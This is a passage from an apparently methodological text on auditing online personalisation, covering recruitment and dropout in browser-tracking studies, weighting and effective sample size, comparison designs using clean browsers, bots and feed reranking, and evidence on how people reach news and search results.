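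Robin's team recruited from CentERdata's LISS panel, which has about 7,000 members in 4,500 Dutch households. The panel is an unusually good source because Statistics Netherlands drew the households at random from the population register. Bol, Strycharz and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability in a tracked society*, report that 712 members agreed to take part between February and June 2017. When the researchers collected Facebook posts in January and February 2018, only 97 of the 712 supplied any. The analysis also required a survey from the previous November, which 80 of those 97 had completed.

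Some of the other 615 had removed the extension, switched it off or stopped using it. Others may still have had it but did not open Facebook in that browser during those two months, perhaps because they used Facebook only on a phone or not at all, so we can't conclude that all 615 had changed their minds. Many of them were still willing to answer questions, since 567 of the original 712 completed the November survey.

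Haim and Nienierza's small study shows more clearly why people drop out. They sent 800 emails to members of a German-speaking volunteer panel, and added a lottery for five €25 vouchers to the last 300. They also posted requests in local Facebook groups to find students, but this had little effect. In all, 104 people completed the first survey.

| What happened to the 104 | People |
|---|---|
| Did not use Facebook | 18 |
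| Used it only on mobile devices | 3 |
| Used a browser the plug-in did not support | 26 |
| Refused to install the plug-in | 28 |
| Unaccounted for | 6 |
| Installed the plug-in | 23 |

More people were unable to take part (47) than refused (28). Among the 57 who apparently could have installed the plug-in, about half refused, which is close to the rate for Robin. Two weeks later, only 8 of the 23 answered the second survey, leaving 8 complete cases.

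Of the 3,249 people who agreed to let the researchers track them, WebTrack recorded visits from 1,185. Adam and colleagues attribute this drop-off to usability. Participants had to get the extension from Google's store, or add it to Firefox by hand, then open it and log in with an ID.

Rally had an advantage because Mozilla could advertise studies inside Firefox. Its news pilot attracted 2,709 participants over a period that Kohlbrenner and colleagues give as four months in one passage and nearly six in another. This was far more than the median of 157 among the earlier studies they reviewed that built their own recording tools. But another team that used Rally enrolled about 5,000 people after hoping for 100,000, and one of its members blamed a "cumbersome" sign-up process.

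Market research firms can recruit more participants, but many of them also leave soon. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested an extension that changed which posts people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election, to find out whether different ranking could reduce political hostility. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The first survey drew 16,823 responses, the second 5,700 and the last, in January 2025, 3,739.

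Dropout can do less harm to an experiment than to an audit. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned people to different rankings and found that no group dropped out more than another, so they could still compare the groups. Auditors who estimate what the public sees have to assume that the people who stayed see much the same things as the people who left.

### Explaining the study without scaring people away

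Robin's team had to explain clearly what it would record, but it expected that clearer explanations would lead fewer people to join. It worried most about losing people who care about privacy, because their absence would bias the sample. CentERdata found the first consent form too long and complicated, so the team rewrote it without removing any content, worked with a designer and experimented with video. This took longer than expected, and Bodo and colleagues advise others to allow for it.

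*Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of Google's share of the search market, reproduces a shorter notice. The notice said that the extension would collect four types of data, starting with the year before installation, load some pages in the background, and uninstall itself after the study ended on 31 December 2020. Participants can understand these concrete statements and partly check them. The notice also said "We remove all identifying information before it leaves the browser", which is a risky promise, given how easily browsing records identify people.

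Another option is to show people the data they would share, because "browsing data" could mean almost anything to someone who has never seen any. In one version of the survey in *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024), participants saw the actual details their browser would send, such as its version and language, before choosing whether to share them. The notice warned that the researchers would publish the data and that another website might be able to use them to identify the participant's device. A news study could show a sample record with a headline, a source and a position on the page.

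There is better evidence on payment. *Linking surveys and digital trace data* (2022) compared people's willingness to share data from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and health apps. The size of the payment and the method of sharing were particularly important, and the paper relates both to how much work people had to do. In its preprint, higher payments generally raised the sharing rate. The size of this effect may differ when people are asked to install an extension that records for months. But the importance of effort fits what happened with WebTrack and Rally, where researchers could probably gain participants by removing an installation step.

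Lut, Wang and colleagues made participation easy in *How We Browse*. They recruited 31 people with flyers on a university campus, helped them install a Chrome extension in the laboratory and paid each of them $200 for two weeks. Nobody dropped out, although anyone who left early would still have received a share of the money. At $200 each, paying Robin's target of 1,600 people for two weeks would cost $320,000. Large payments can also raise doubts about whether consent is freely given.

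### How the people who remain differ

Bol and colleagues compared the 80 people who had both Facebook data and survey answers with the 487 who had only survey answers. The tracked group was younger (42 on average, against 49), included more women (65% against 49%) and was more confident online (4.13 against 3.88 on a five-point scale). The confidence comparison covers only 457 of the 567 people because the researchers excluded those who answered "I don't know". If the excluded people were the least confident, the real gap may be larger. The groups did not differ significantly in education, income, trust in online companies or knowledge of personalised marketing.

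However, both groups had already agreed to take part in the tracking study, so the comparison shows who went on to supply Facebook data but doesn't cover the people who refused at the start.

Other projects' samples have been skewed in similar ways. WebTrack's participants under-represented older people, especially older women, and people with less education. Of Haim and Nienierza's 23 participants, 21 had a degree or the qualification needed to enter university. In the sample that Stray and colleagues analysed, 62% identified as Democrats or leaned that way, which matters in a study of political content.

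Members of commercial panels are also unusual because they regularly answer surveys for money. *Stress Bytes* (2025), a study of internet use and stress with a German panel, excluded people who spent more than a quarter of their online time on survey websites. It started with a larger sample to allow for dropout, and lost 23% of its participants between the first and last surveys. The paper cites earlier research in which tracked panel members had much the same attitudes to privacy as untracked members from the same country. This is mildly reassuring, but people who refuse to join any panel appear in neither group.

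Adam and colleagues add that many researchers use the same commercial panels, so one panel's bias can affect many studies. These studies may then get similar results because they observed the same unusual people. Adam and colleagues knew of no tracking study that used a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Robin did start with a probability sample, but by early 2018 the Facebook data came from 97 people who had selected themselves at several stages, so the random draw could no longer guarantee that they resembled the Dutch population.

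### What weighting can and cannot repair

Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some people more heavily than others. Bol and colleagues tracked 52 women and 28 men, while 51.3% of their 567 survey respondents were women. To match the survey's gender balance, they would have had to count each tracked woman as 0.79 of a person and each tracked man as 1.39.

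Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common approximation expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 80² / 86.6 ≈ 74.

Correcting for gender would therefore reduce the effective sample size by the equivalent of six participants. Corrections for age, education and political views would reduce it by more. Kohlbrenner and colleagues suggest iterative proportional fitting for Rally, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on all of them.

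Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who took part resemble those who did not. If two women have the same age and education, and one refuses the extension because she wants to keep an illness private, weighting makes the other count for both. If advertisers target the woman who refused with medicines, the study will miss this however carefully the researchers choose the weights. They could also weight by attitudes to privacy, but they would need to survey the people who refused.

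Weighting also cannot make up for people who are missing altogether. If nobody over 80 installed the extension, there are no records from that group to weight. And if a participant did half her reading in another browser, a larger weight only multiplies the half that the researchers have.

### Participants who are only partly recorded

Adam and colleagues distinguish errors of representation, where a study has the wrong mix of people, from errors of measurement, where its records about them are wrong or incomplete. Partial tracking is an error of measurement. It is easy to overlook because the participant still appears in the data, only with less activity.

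Someone may install an extension in Chrome but read the *City Gazette* in Safari, on another computer or on her phone. Robin's participants could also switch off the extension or browse in private mode at any time. In each case the records would understate how much news the person read. WebTrack reminds participants who turn on its own private mode to turn it off again, which should at least reduce the number who forget.

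A change of browser can cause problems before recording begins. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, explains that browser stores do not let researchers pass a participant's ID to the extension during installation. Its solution is to save the ID in a cookie during sign-up and retrieve it after installation. A cookie stays in one browser, however, so this fails if someone starts the survey on one device and installs the extension on another.

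Researchers can check whether an extension was working. The one used by Lut and colleagues sent a signal every five minutes while the browser was open and online. Such a signal lets researchers distinguish a participant who visited no news sites from one who had removed the extension. It could have helped explain Robin's 615 missing people, although it would not have shown what they did in other browsers.

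Asking people how much they do on untracked devices and browsers is a poor substitute for recording it. Lut and colleagues found that 81% of their participants overestimated their time online, by an average of 4.5 hours a day. Some of this apparent overestimation could be time on phones and in other browsers, because the survey asked about time online in general while the extension recorded only Chrome on desktop computers.

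Shared computers cause the opposite problem, because the records then include someone else's browsing. WebTrack requires a personal login, but it would still record a relative who used the browser while the participant was logged in. Some commercial trackers ask people to indicate who is using the device, which works only if everyone remembers. Other researchers have studied only people who live alone. This keeps relatives out of the records but also excludes most parents of young children, who may well receive different advertisements.

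### Whether people behave differently when observed

A participant who knows about the recording might avoid searching for an embarrassing symptom, or read more serious news than usual. Researchers call this reactivity. It affects an audit by changing both what the participant clicks on and what she sees next, because websites use her clicks to personalise content.

Researchers would like participants to forget about the extension, but Bodo and colleagues felt legally and ethically obliged to keep people aware of when they were being observed. An icon that lights up during recording supports consent but may make the data less reliable.

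Lut and colleagues tested for reactivity by comparing the first week of their study with the second. They reasoned that participants would think about the recording most at the beginning and gradually return to their normal habits. They found no significant change in how much people browsed or the kinds of website they visited. This may mean that observation made no difference, or that participants stayed aware of it and behaved differently for the whole two weeks. With 31 people, the test could also have missed a modest change.

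A comparison with browsing from before the installation would be more informative. The extension in *Market or Markets?* collected data from the year before participants joined, so the study could not have affected their browsing in that period. Participants might still delete embarrassing entries before installing the extension, and collecting a year of past browsing is more intrusive than collecting only what follows installation.

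### Why thousands of posts can be a small sample

Haim and Nienierza's 43,410 posts came from the feeds of only 23 people. Someone who follows three newspapers will see news in her feed every day, so her thousandth post adds little to what the first few hundred showed. The plug-in also recorded 6,778 posts more than once.

Statisticians estimate the loss with a number called the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

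where *m* is the average number of posts per person and *ρ* measures how much more alike one person's posts are than posts from different people. If *ρ* is 0, they are no more alike. If it is 1, each person's posts are all the same in the respect that interests the researchers. Dividing the number of posts by *D* gives the effective sample size.

Suppose *ρ* is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. Haim and Nienierza had about 1,887 posts per person, so

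*D* = 1 + 1,886 × 0.1 ≈ 190, and 43,410 / 190 ≈ 230.

Robin's 97 Facebook users supplied only 5,611 posts, or about 58 each, so

*D* = 1 + 57 × 0.1 = 6.7, and 5,611 / 6.7 ≈ 840.

On this assumption, Robin's much smaller collection has an effective sample size more than three times as large. If 20% of the posts in Haim and Nienierza's study were news, treating every post as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, while using the effective sample size would give about 5 points. Recording the same 23 people for another year would hardly reduce this margin, because with this value of *ρ* their effective sample size cannot exceed 23 / 0.1 = 230.

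Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that everyone supplies a similar number of posts, and a few heavy users can dominate a real dataset. Haim and Nienierza would also have only 23 cases, one per participant, for testing whether older people see more political posts than younger people, since age varies only from person to person.

Bol and colleagues dealt with this by combining each person's posts and checking whether that person had seen any from a given industry. This was the right choice, but with only 80 people, they could only estimate that men's odds of seeing car industry posts were between 2 and 46 times women's.

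## How records become evidence of personalisation

At eight in the morning, one participant's extension records a football story at the top of the *City Gazette*'s front page. Ten minutes later, another participant's extension records a story about the new tram line in the same position. The records show that the two people received different pages, but not why. The *Gazette*'s software may have picked football for a known fan, or an editor may have moved the stories between the two visits.

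Browser records can by themselves support the claim that the pages differed, which is a claim about exposure. They aren't enough to support the claim that the site used data about the readers to choose the stories, which is about cause, or the claim that the football story changed what someone thinks or does, which is about effect. To support those two claims, researchers have to find out what would have happened otherwise, usually by arranging a second page or a second group of people that differs in only one respect.

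### What can make two pages differ

Many differences are unrelated to a visitor's profile. Search results change by the hour, a hotel's price may rise because someone has just booked a room, and large sites run on several data centres whose copies don't always match. Many sites also run A/B tests, which show randomly chosen visitors a different version of a page. Each cause needs its own comparison. In the table, a clean browser has no cookies, history or login.

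| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Time | One clean browser repeats the request later |
| Place | Identical clean browsers send the request at the same moment from different cities |
| Device | Clean browsers in the same place present themselves as different devices |
| Chance, or differences between servers | Two identical clean browsers send the same request at the same moment |
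| The site's experiments | Many identical new accounts repeat the request for days, to see whether a difference stays with one account |
| The person's own choices | The site's ranked feed and a plain list of posts from the accounts she follows, recorded together |
| The site's profile of the person | Her logged-in browser and a clean one send the same request at the same moment from the same place, and the researchers subtract the differences due to chance |

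Selecting results by city is also personalisation, but a site can do it without a profile of the user. Researchers may also fail to notice that a site has assigned a machine the wrong location. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and nine of them received Google results with British links. Google had apparently placed those nine in the United Kingdom. If the researchers had put one kind of account on the nine and another kind on the other 13, they would have mistaken the effect of location for a dramatic difference between the accounts.

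A site's own experiments are particularly hard to rule out as the cause of differences between people's pages. Random variation between requests averages out over many requests, but a site may keep a visitor in the same version of an experiment for weeks, so that her page differs from other people's every time she loads it. Auditors might find the reason by collecting records from more people, but not by collecting more from her.

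Search results can also depend on the previous search. When Hannák and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. This effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they left at least 11 minutes between searches.

### Measuring overlap and order

To say how different two lists are, researchers need a number. The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap:

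*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The numerator is the number of items that appear in both lists, and the denominator is the number of distinct items across the two. Lists containing the same items score 1, and lists with no items in common score 0.

Suppose a participant and two clean browsers search for "tram line" at the same time from the same place, and each receives ten results. The clean browsers share eight results and have 12 different results between them, so their index is 8/12, or 0.67. The participant and a clean browser share six results and have 14 different results between them, so their index is 6/14, or 0.43.

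The difference of 0.24 needs explaining. Without the second clean browser, the researchers would have compared 0.43 with a perfect score of 1 and attributed ordinary noise to the profile as well. The participant's list differs from a clean one in four results out of ten, and noise alone accounts for two of them, so the 0.24 does not mean that the site personalised 24% of the results.

One set of three lists, one from the participant and two from clean browsers, can't establish that personalisation made the participant's list differ. If the lists differed only by random variation, each of the three pairs would be equally likely to be the most alike, so the two clean browsers' lists would be the closest pair one time in three. Suppose the researchers repeat the test with 100 participants and, leaving ties aside, the clean browsers' lists are the closest pair for 60 of them. Luck would produce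 about 33, so it isn't a plausible explanation. A hundred searches by one participant would be weaker evidence, because she might have been in one of the site's experiments throughout.

The Jaccard index ignores order, which matters in search results and feeds because people mostly look at the top. Kendall's tau compares the order of the *n* items that two lists share:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

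Here *C* is the number of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. If one list runs W, X, Y, Z and the other W, Y, X, Z, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Researchers can also go down both lists and count the positions that hold different items. The measures can give very different impressions of the same change to a list of ten:

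| Change | Jaccard index | Kendall's tau | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top two results swap places | 1 | 0.96 | 20% |
| The bottom two results swap places | 1 | 0.96 | 20% |
| A new result replaces the last one | 0.82 | 1 | 10% |
| A new result enters at the top and pushes the others down | 0.82 | 1 | 100% |

None of the three distinguishes a swap at the top of a list from one at the bottom, though readers are far more likely to notice a swap at the top. A study should therefore report overlap and order separately and say where in the list the changes occurred.

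### Paired searches on Google and Bing

Hannák and colleagues first published their study of Google in 2013 and later added Bing and DuckDuckGo. They recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each $2. Participants set their browsers to use the researchers' proxy and opened a web page that automatically ran 80 searches.

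Whenever a participant's search reached the proxy, two scripted browsers logged in to new accounts and ran the same search at the same time. The proxy sent all three searches to the same address at the search engine to avoid differences between data centres. The new accounts had almost no history, so the differences between their results showed how much results varied for reasons other than personalisation. If a participant's results differed from a new account's by more than this, the excess counted as personalisation.

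Averaged over all positions on the page, the excess was 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. The top results differed less than those further down. Hannák and colleagues found the excess statistically significant at every position, but their test appears to treat each participant's 80 searches as independent. The figures count changed positions, so one local shop inserted near the top could make most of a page count as different.

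The Google figure has another weakness. Google's encrypted site rejected searches that came through the proxy, so participants used the unencrypted site while the new accounts used the encrypted one. In a week-long comparison, results from two browsers on the encrypted site had an average Jaccard index of 0.998, compared with 0.95 when one browser used the unencrypted site. Hannák and colleagues concluded that encryption mattered less than noise, which is true of the order of results (a tau of 0.88 between encrypted browsers and 0.79 between mixed ones) but not of which results appeared. Because both new accounts used encryption, the noise control could not remove this difference. Google also turned off some personalisation on the unencrypted site, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 11.7%.

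When the researchers read the most personalised Google results, they found that most of the differences concerned location. Participants were shown shop branches near different places, even though the proxy gave everyone the same network address. Google presumably got their locations from their accounts. The paired searches could show that something about the participants' accounts affected the results, but the researchers had to guess what it was by reading them.

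### Comparisons inside the participant's browser

Conditions are harder to keep equal in an extension study than with a proxy, because volunteers load pages at different times and in different places. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, by Ulloa and colleagues, describes automated browsers that start each search at the same minute and erase their cookies and history before the next one.

An extension could approximate a controlled comparison. When a participant searches, it could send the same search twice more from her computer, without her cookies or login, so that all three requests share the same time, place and device. With only one extra search, the researchers would have no measure of noise. The site might still recognise her network address, so the extra results might not be entirely free of personalisation, and a burst of identical searches might look automated.

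None of this works for a social media feed, because a clean browser follows nobody and has no feed to compare. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each participant's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, the study's browser extension collected the first ten posts in the algorithmic Twitter feed of each of 806 American users. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Because both lists were for the same person at the same moment, the person's choice of accounts could not explain the difference between them.

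The ranked lists contained more emotional posts and more hostility towards the other political party. To test whether the algorithm had learned that people enjoy such posts, Milli and colleagues mixed the two lists and asked participants about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Participants did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had selected. This counts against the idea that the algorithm was just giving people what they wanted, although people may claim more high-minded tastes in a survey than they show when they scroll.

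*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for political accounts on Twitter. It reports that the algorithm concentrated attention on fewer accounts, largely because it gave so much exposure to the platform's owner, Elon Musk.

A chronological list is a useful baseline, but it is not neutral. It favours accounts that post often, and a person may have followed some of those accounts because the algorithm recommended them.

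### Accounts with a known history

To find out which data a site uses, researchers can compare sock puppets that differ in one detail. After their study of real users, Hannák and colleagues compared, for example, accounts registered as male, female and "other", with a second female account to measure noise. The accounts ran 120 searches a day for 30 days. On Google and Bing, only being logged in and the location of the network address measurably changed the results. Age, gender, browser and search history did not. One set of accounts made 24 news searches a day and always clicked on the same news site when it appeared, yet that site did not rise in their results.

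These null results don't prove that Google ignored people's history, since the artificial accounts had a month of it and real accounts had years. Hannák and colleagues say that their method can detect personalisation but cannot show that there is none.

It is also difficult to change one detail alone. In *Why am I seeing this*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) use a language model to invent people who differ mainly in one attribute, such as age or income, and then compare the advertisements that websites show them. The model also writes each person's weekly schedule and browsing history. If it gives the older person more visits to gardening sites, a difference in advertisements may be due to the gardening rather than the age. Expert reviewers found the invented people credible on the whole but noticed some stereotyping, which would cause this problem.

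*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* describes a stricter set-up, in which 360 bots used new accounts registered as men between 30 and 40 with common American names. The researchers divided the bots into six groups of 60 and gave each group a different political viewing history. Differences between the groups are therefore likely to come from the videos they watched, though it is possible that no real person has ever watched the same sequence.

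### Bots that begin with a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, avoided invented histories. They used records from the audience measurement company Nielsen, which had tracked the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans. From these they selected 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with far-right videos. They wanted to know whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to more partisan videos than they would otherwise watch. For each history, the experiment worked as follows:

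1. Four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the same 60 videos from the person's history, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot.
2. One bot continued with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched.
3. The other three ignored the person and followed a rule. One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.
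4. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the bots.

They repeated the experiment two or three times for most histories, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts. On average, the rule-following bots ended up with videos that were less partisan than the person's. If the recommendations pushed people towards extremes, the bots' videos should have been more partisan. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

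Another part of the study shows more directly that viewing history affects recommendations. The bots all started with the same 30 far-right videos, then some kept watching far-right videos while others switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations of the bots that had switched looked like a centrist's. Their homepages changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. Since the bots had watched the same videos before the switch, what they watched afterwards explains the difference between the two groups.

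Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between a person's real viewing history and a rule-following bot's as the person's own preference. But the person watched those videos on YouTube, with recommendations beside them, and may have clicked on some. The experiment therefore compares a person who sometimes follows recommendations with a bot that always does. It can't show what the person would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing. The bots also watched at high speed, for half as long as the person had and for no more than ten minutes per video, which may have affected what YouTube learned from them. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to recommend less "borderline" content.

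Popularity is another possible explanation for a political slant in recommendations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* tests this by calculating which videos bots would have received if TikTok had chosen them using publicly visible measures, such as views, likes and a channel's followers. It then compares the expected balance of Republican and Democratic videos with the balance the bots saw. This can rule out popularity as measured by the public data, but not the influence of data that only TikTok has, such as how long viewers keep watching.

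### Changing the feed to measure its effect

Experiments on the effects of personalisation need human participants because bots have no opinions to change. Researchers can use a browser extension to show different feeds to randomly assigned groups without the platform's help.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike supporters of the other party, in an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Science* published their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the experiment in more detail.

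When a participant opened the feed, the extension intercepted it and sent it to a server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and a post with at least four of them counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then spent seven days moving hostile posts far down the feed for one group and adding hostile posts to the feed of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds went through the same process and took just as long to load but kept their original order.

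| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, on a 100-point scale | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both effects are in the expected direction, which makes the result more convincing than either would be alone, but both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. Oddly, a 23% increase in exposure had about as much effect as a 91% reduction, though with intervals this wide the similarity may be a coincidence. Answers to survey questions inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had gone by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended.

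The experiment shows what happens when someone changes the order of a feed, but not why X chose the original order. X may have placed a hostile post near the top because of the participant's profile, because the post was popular with everyone, or because she followed its author. Moving the post down has the same effect on her in each case. To investigate X's reasons, researchers would also need to know which posts X considered but left out. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* explains that an extension normally has access only to the posts the platform has already selected.

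In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, five alternative rankings together narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. Part of this came from participants feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would call an improvement. One ranking added posts from reliable news organisations until they made up as much as 15% of the feed, but participants who received it showed no measurable gain in news knowledge.

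Even six months of reranking can't show what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone. The people participants follow would then also see different posts, and might write different ones. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effect, but they could not test it. Their extension also did not rerank the feeds on participants' phones.

### Switching the platform's own algorithm on and off

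Researchers can learn little about the effects of an existing ranking by testing an invented one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in 2023. Several hundred participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed to a file on their own computer, and then uploaded the file. The researchers used these files to see what the algorithm promoted, and the random assignment allowed them to measure its effects.

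Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither change affected hostility between the parties.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was switched off. If so, an experiment that switches an algorithm off and finds no change does not prove that the algorithm never had an effect. However, participants had chosen their original feeds. The 24% who had preferred the chronological feed may have been more easily influenced by something new than the others, so the direction of the switch may not fully explain the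 asymmetry.

The timing of an experiment can also affect its results. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed reduces engagement on average but increases it in about a third of months. A seven-week study could fall in an unusual period.

Behaviour may also change when opinions do not. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a study that used participants' browsers to show them Twitter's algorithmic feed for one week and the chronological feed for another. Switching feeds affected what people saw and did more than their views of the platform and the information they got there. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports a similar gap for YouTube. The researchers built a slanted and a balanced version of its recommendations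 and let people choose what to watch. The version people were given had little effect on their political attitudes, at least after a single session of up to five videos.

### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| The content differs | Records of the same page or search from two people |
| It differs by more than chance | Simultaneous requests from many participants, each paired with two identical clean browsers |
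| The profile caused the difference | The same, with place and device also held constant and enough people to rule out the site's experiments |
| A particular detail, such as age, caused it | Accounts that differ only in that detail, plus a duplicate account to measure noise |
| The ranking caused it, not the person's choice of accounts | The ranked and chronological feeds of the same person, recorded at the same moment |
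| A change in the feed changed the person | Random assignment to an altered or unaltered feed, with the outcome measured in both groups |
| The platform's own algorithm changed the person | Random assignment to that algorithm or an alternative, including people who have not used the algorithm before |

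## What observation has shown in news and search

How much personalisation matters for news depends partly on how people reach it. People who type in a newspaper's address may see a front page that editors arranged for everyone, while search engines and social networks rank stories before people see them. Robin's records helped show how people in the Netherlands reached news.

### Routes to news in the Netherlands

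In *News website, search engine or social media?*, Möller, van de Velde and colleagues combined survey answers from 302 Dutch internet users with their browser records from January 2017 to February 2018. The sample was not random, though it resembled the Dutch population in age, income and gender.

The researchers grouped people by the route they usually took to news. Of these people, 33% mostly went straight to news sites, 32% mostly arrived through search, 25% combined the two with a little social media, and only about 11% relied mainly on social media. Most people had used more than one route. At least once, 81% had reached news through search, 79% through a news site's home page and 50% through social media.

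Möller and colleagues conclude that most news use is incidental, a by-product of looking for something else. However, their figures are percentages of people, and a claim about most news use should be based on percentages of visits. Suppose three people each open 20 articles on a newspaper's site, while seven people each reach one article through a search. Search is then the usual route for seven of the ten people but accounts for only 7 of the 67 articles.

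In a second Dutch study, *News for you!* (2021), Vermeer used a browser plug-in to collect more than a million pages from 175 news sites, search engines and social media sites over eight months in 2017 and 2018. The analysis used Markov chains to estimate how likely each kind of page was to come next, given the page a person was on. People often went directly to a favourite outlet, typically a mainstream one, and kept browsing there. They strongly preferred entertainment to any other news topic. Social media also offered plenty of entertainment news, but people did not necessarily start there.

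The two results are compatible if a minority of regular readers open most of the pages. They aren't independent, though. Both come from Amsterdam researchers in nearly the same months, and each study has at least one author who also worked on the Robin paper, so some people may have taken part in both.

Neither study recorded phone use, where much social media activity takes place, so the 11% is probably too low even for 2017. It is also weak evidence of how people find news now.

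Möller and colleagues also used the survey answers to test part of the "filter bubble" argument that algorithms surround people with content matching their existing views. If feeds detect extreme opinions and cater to them, people with extreme opinions should favour social media as a source of news. The researchers found no such preference, but people with a strong interest in politics and people who distrusted the news media did favour social media over news sites. Möller and colleagues suggest that politically interested people train the algorithm to show them more news. They may also follow more newspapers and journalists, and records of how people reached the news can't separate the two explanations on their own.

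### Results shown and results followed on Google

To separate a system's selection from a user's choice, researchers need to record the items that people passed over. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed*, did this during the American election campaigns of 2018 and 2020. Their extension saved a copy of each page of Google results on a participant's screen, and a program extracted the links. The researchers then compared three sets of links:

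- exposure, meaning the links on the first page of results
- follows, meaning the results that people went on to visit
- overall engagement, meaning all the addresses in their browser history, however they had got there.

The researchers scored each news site from −1 (its articles were shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). When averaging the scores on a results page, they gave more weight to sites near the top. They also used existing lists to identify unreliable news sites.

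The table gives the main figures from the 2022 manuscript, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. The "partisan gap" is the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with recorded results pages | 276 | 459 |
| Results pages | 105,327 | 227,659 |
| Partisan gap in results shown | 0.062 | 0.037 |
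| Partisan gap in results followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Partisan gap in overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |
| Results pages with at least one unreliable site | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Unreliable share of results followed | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Unreliable share of overall engagement | 3.03% | 1.86% |

The published samples are slightly smaller. *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023) reports 275 and 418 participants.

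In both years, strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed least in the results Google showed them. In 2020, that gap was slightly larger than the difference between the scores of *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. The gap in overall engagement that year equalled the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, which is further to the right.

Some of the small gap in exposure came from differences in what people searched for. When Robertson and colleagues adjusted for participants' search terms and characteristics such as age, they found no consistent link between party and the partisanship of the results. Strong Republicans followed more right-leaning results than independents did, even after adjustment for search terms. The results strong Democrats followed did not differ consistently in partisanship from those independents followed, although strong Democrats' overall engagement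 was further to the left.

The researchers attribute these differences mainly to users' choices. This explanation is convincing for which of the displayed results users followed, because both groups had similar sites to choose from. It is less convincing for overall engagement. If a participant opened a Breitbart article because Facebook had put it at the top of her feed, the study would count the visit as engagement outside Google, even though Facebook's ranking had contributed to it.

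The records also cover different periods. The extension saved results pages only while people had it installed, but the browser history went back further. So did the Google account history, which the researchers used to identify follows in 2018. In 2020 they replaced it with their own record of the active tab, which made the comparison between results shown and results followed cleaner. The exposure figures for unreliable news count whole results pages, while the other figures count individual links. Most pages contain several links, so the share of all links that led to unreliable sites was probably lower than the table's exposure figures.

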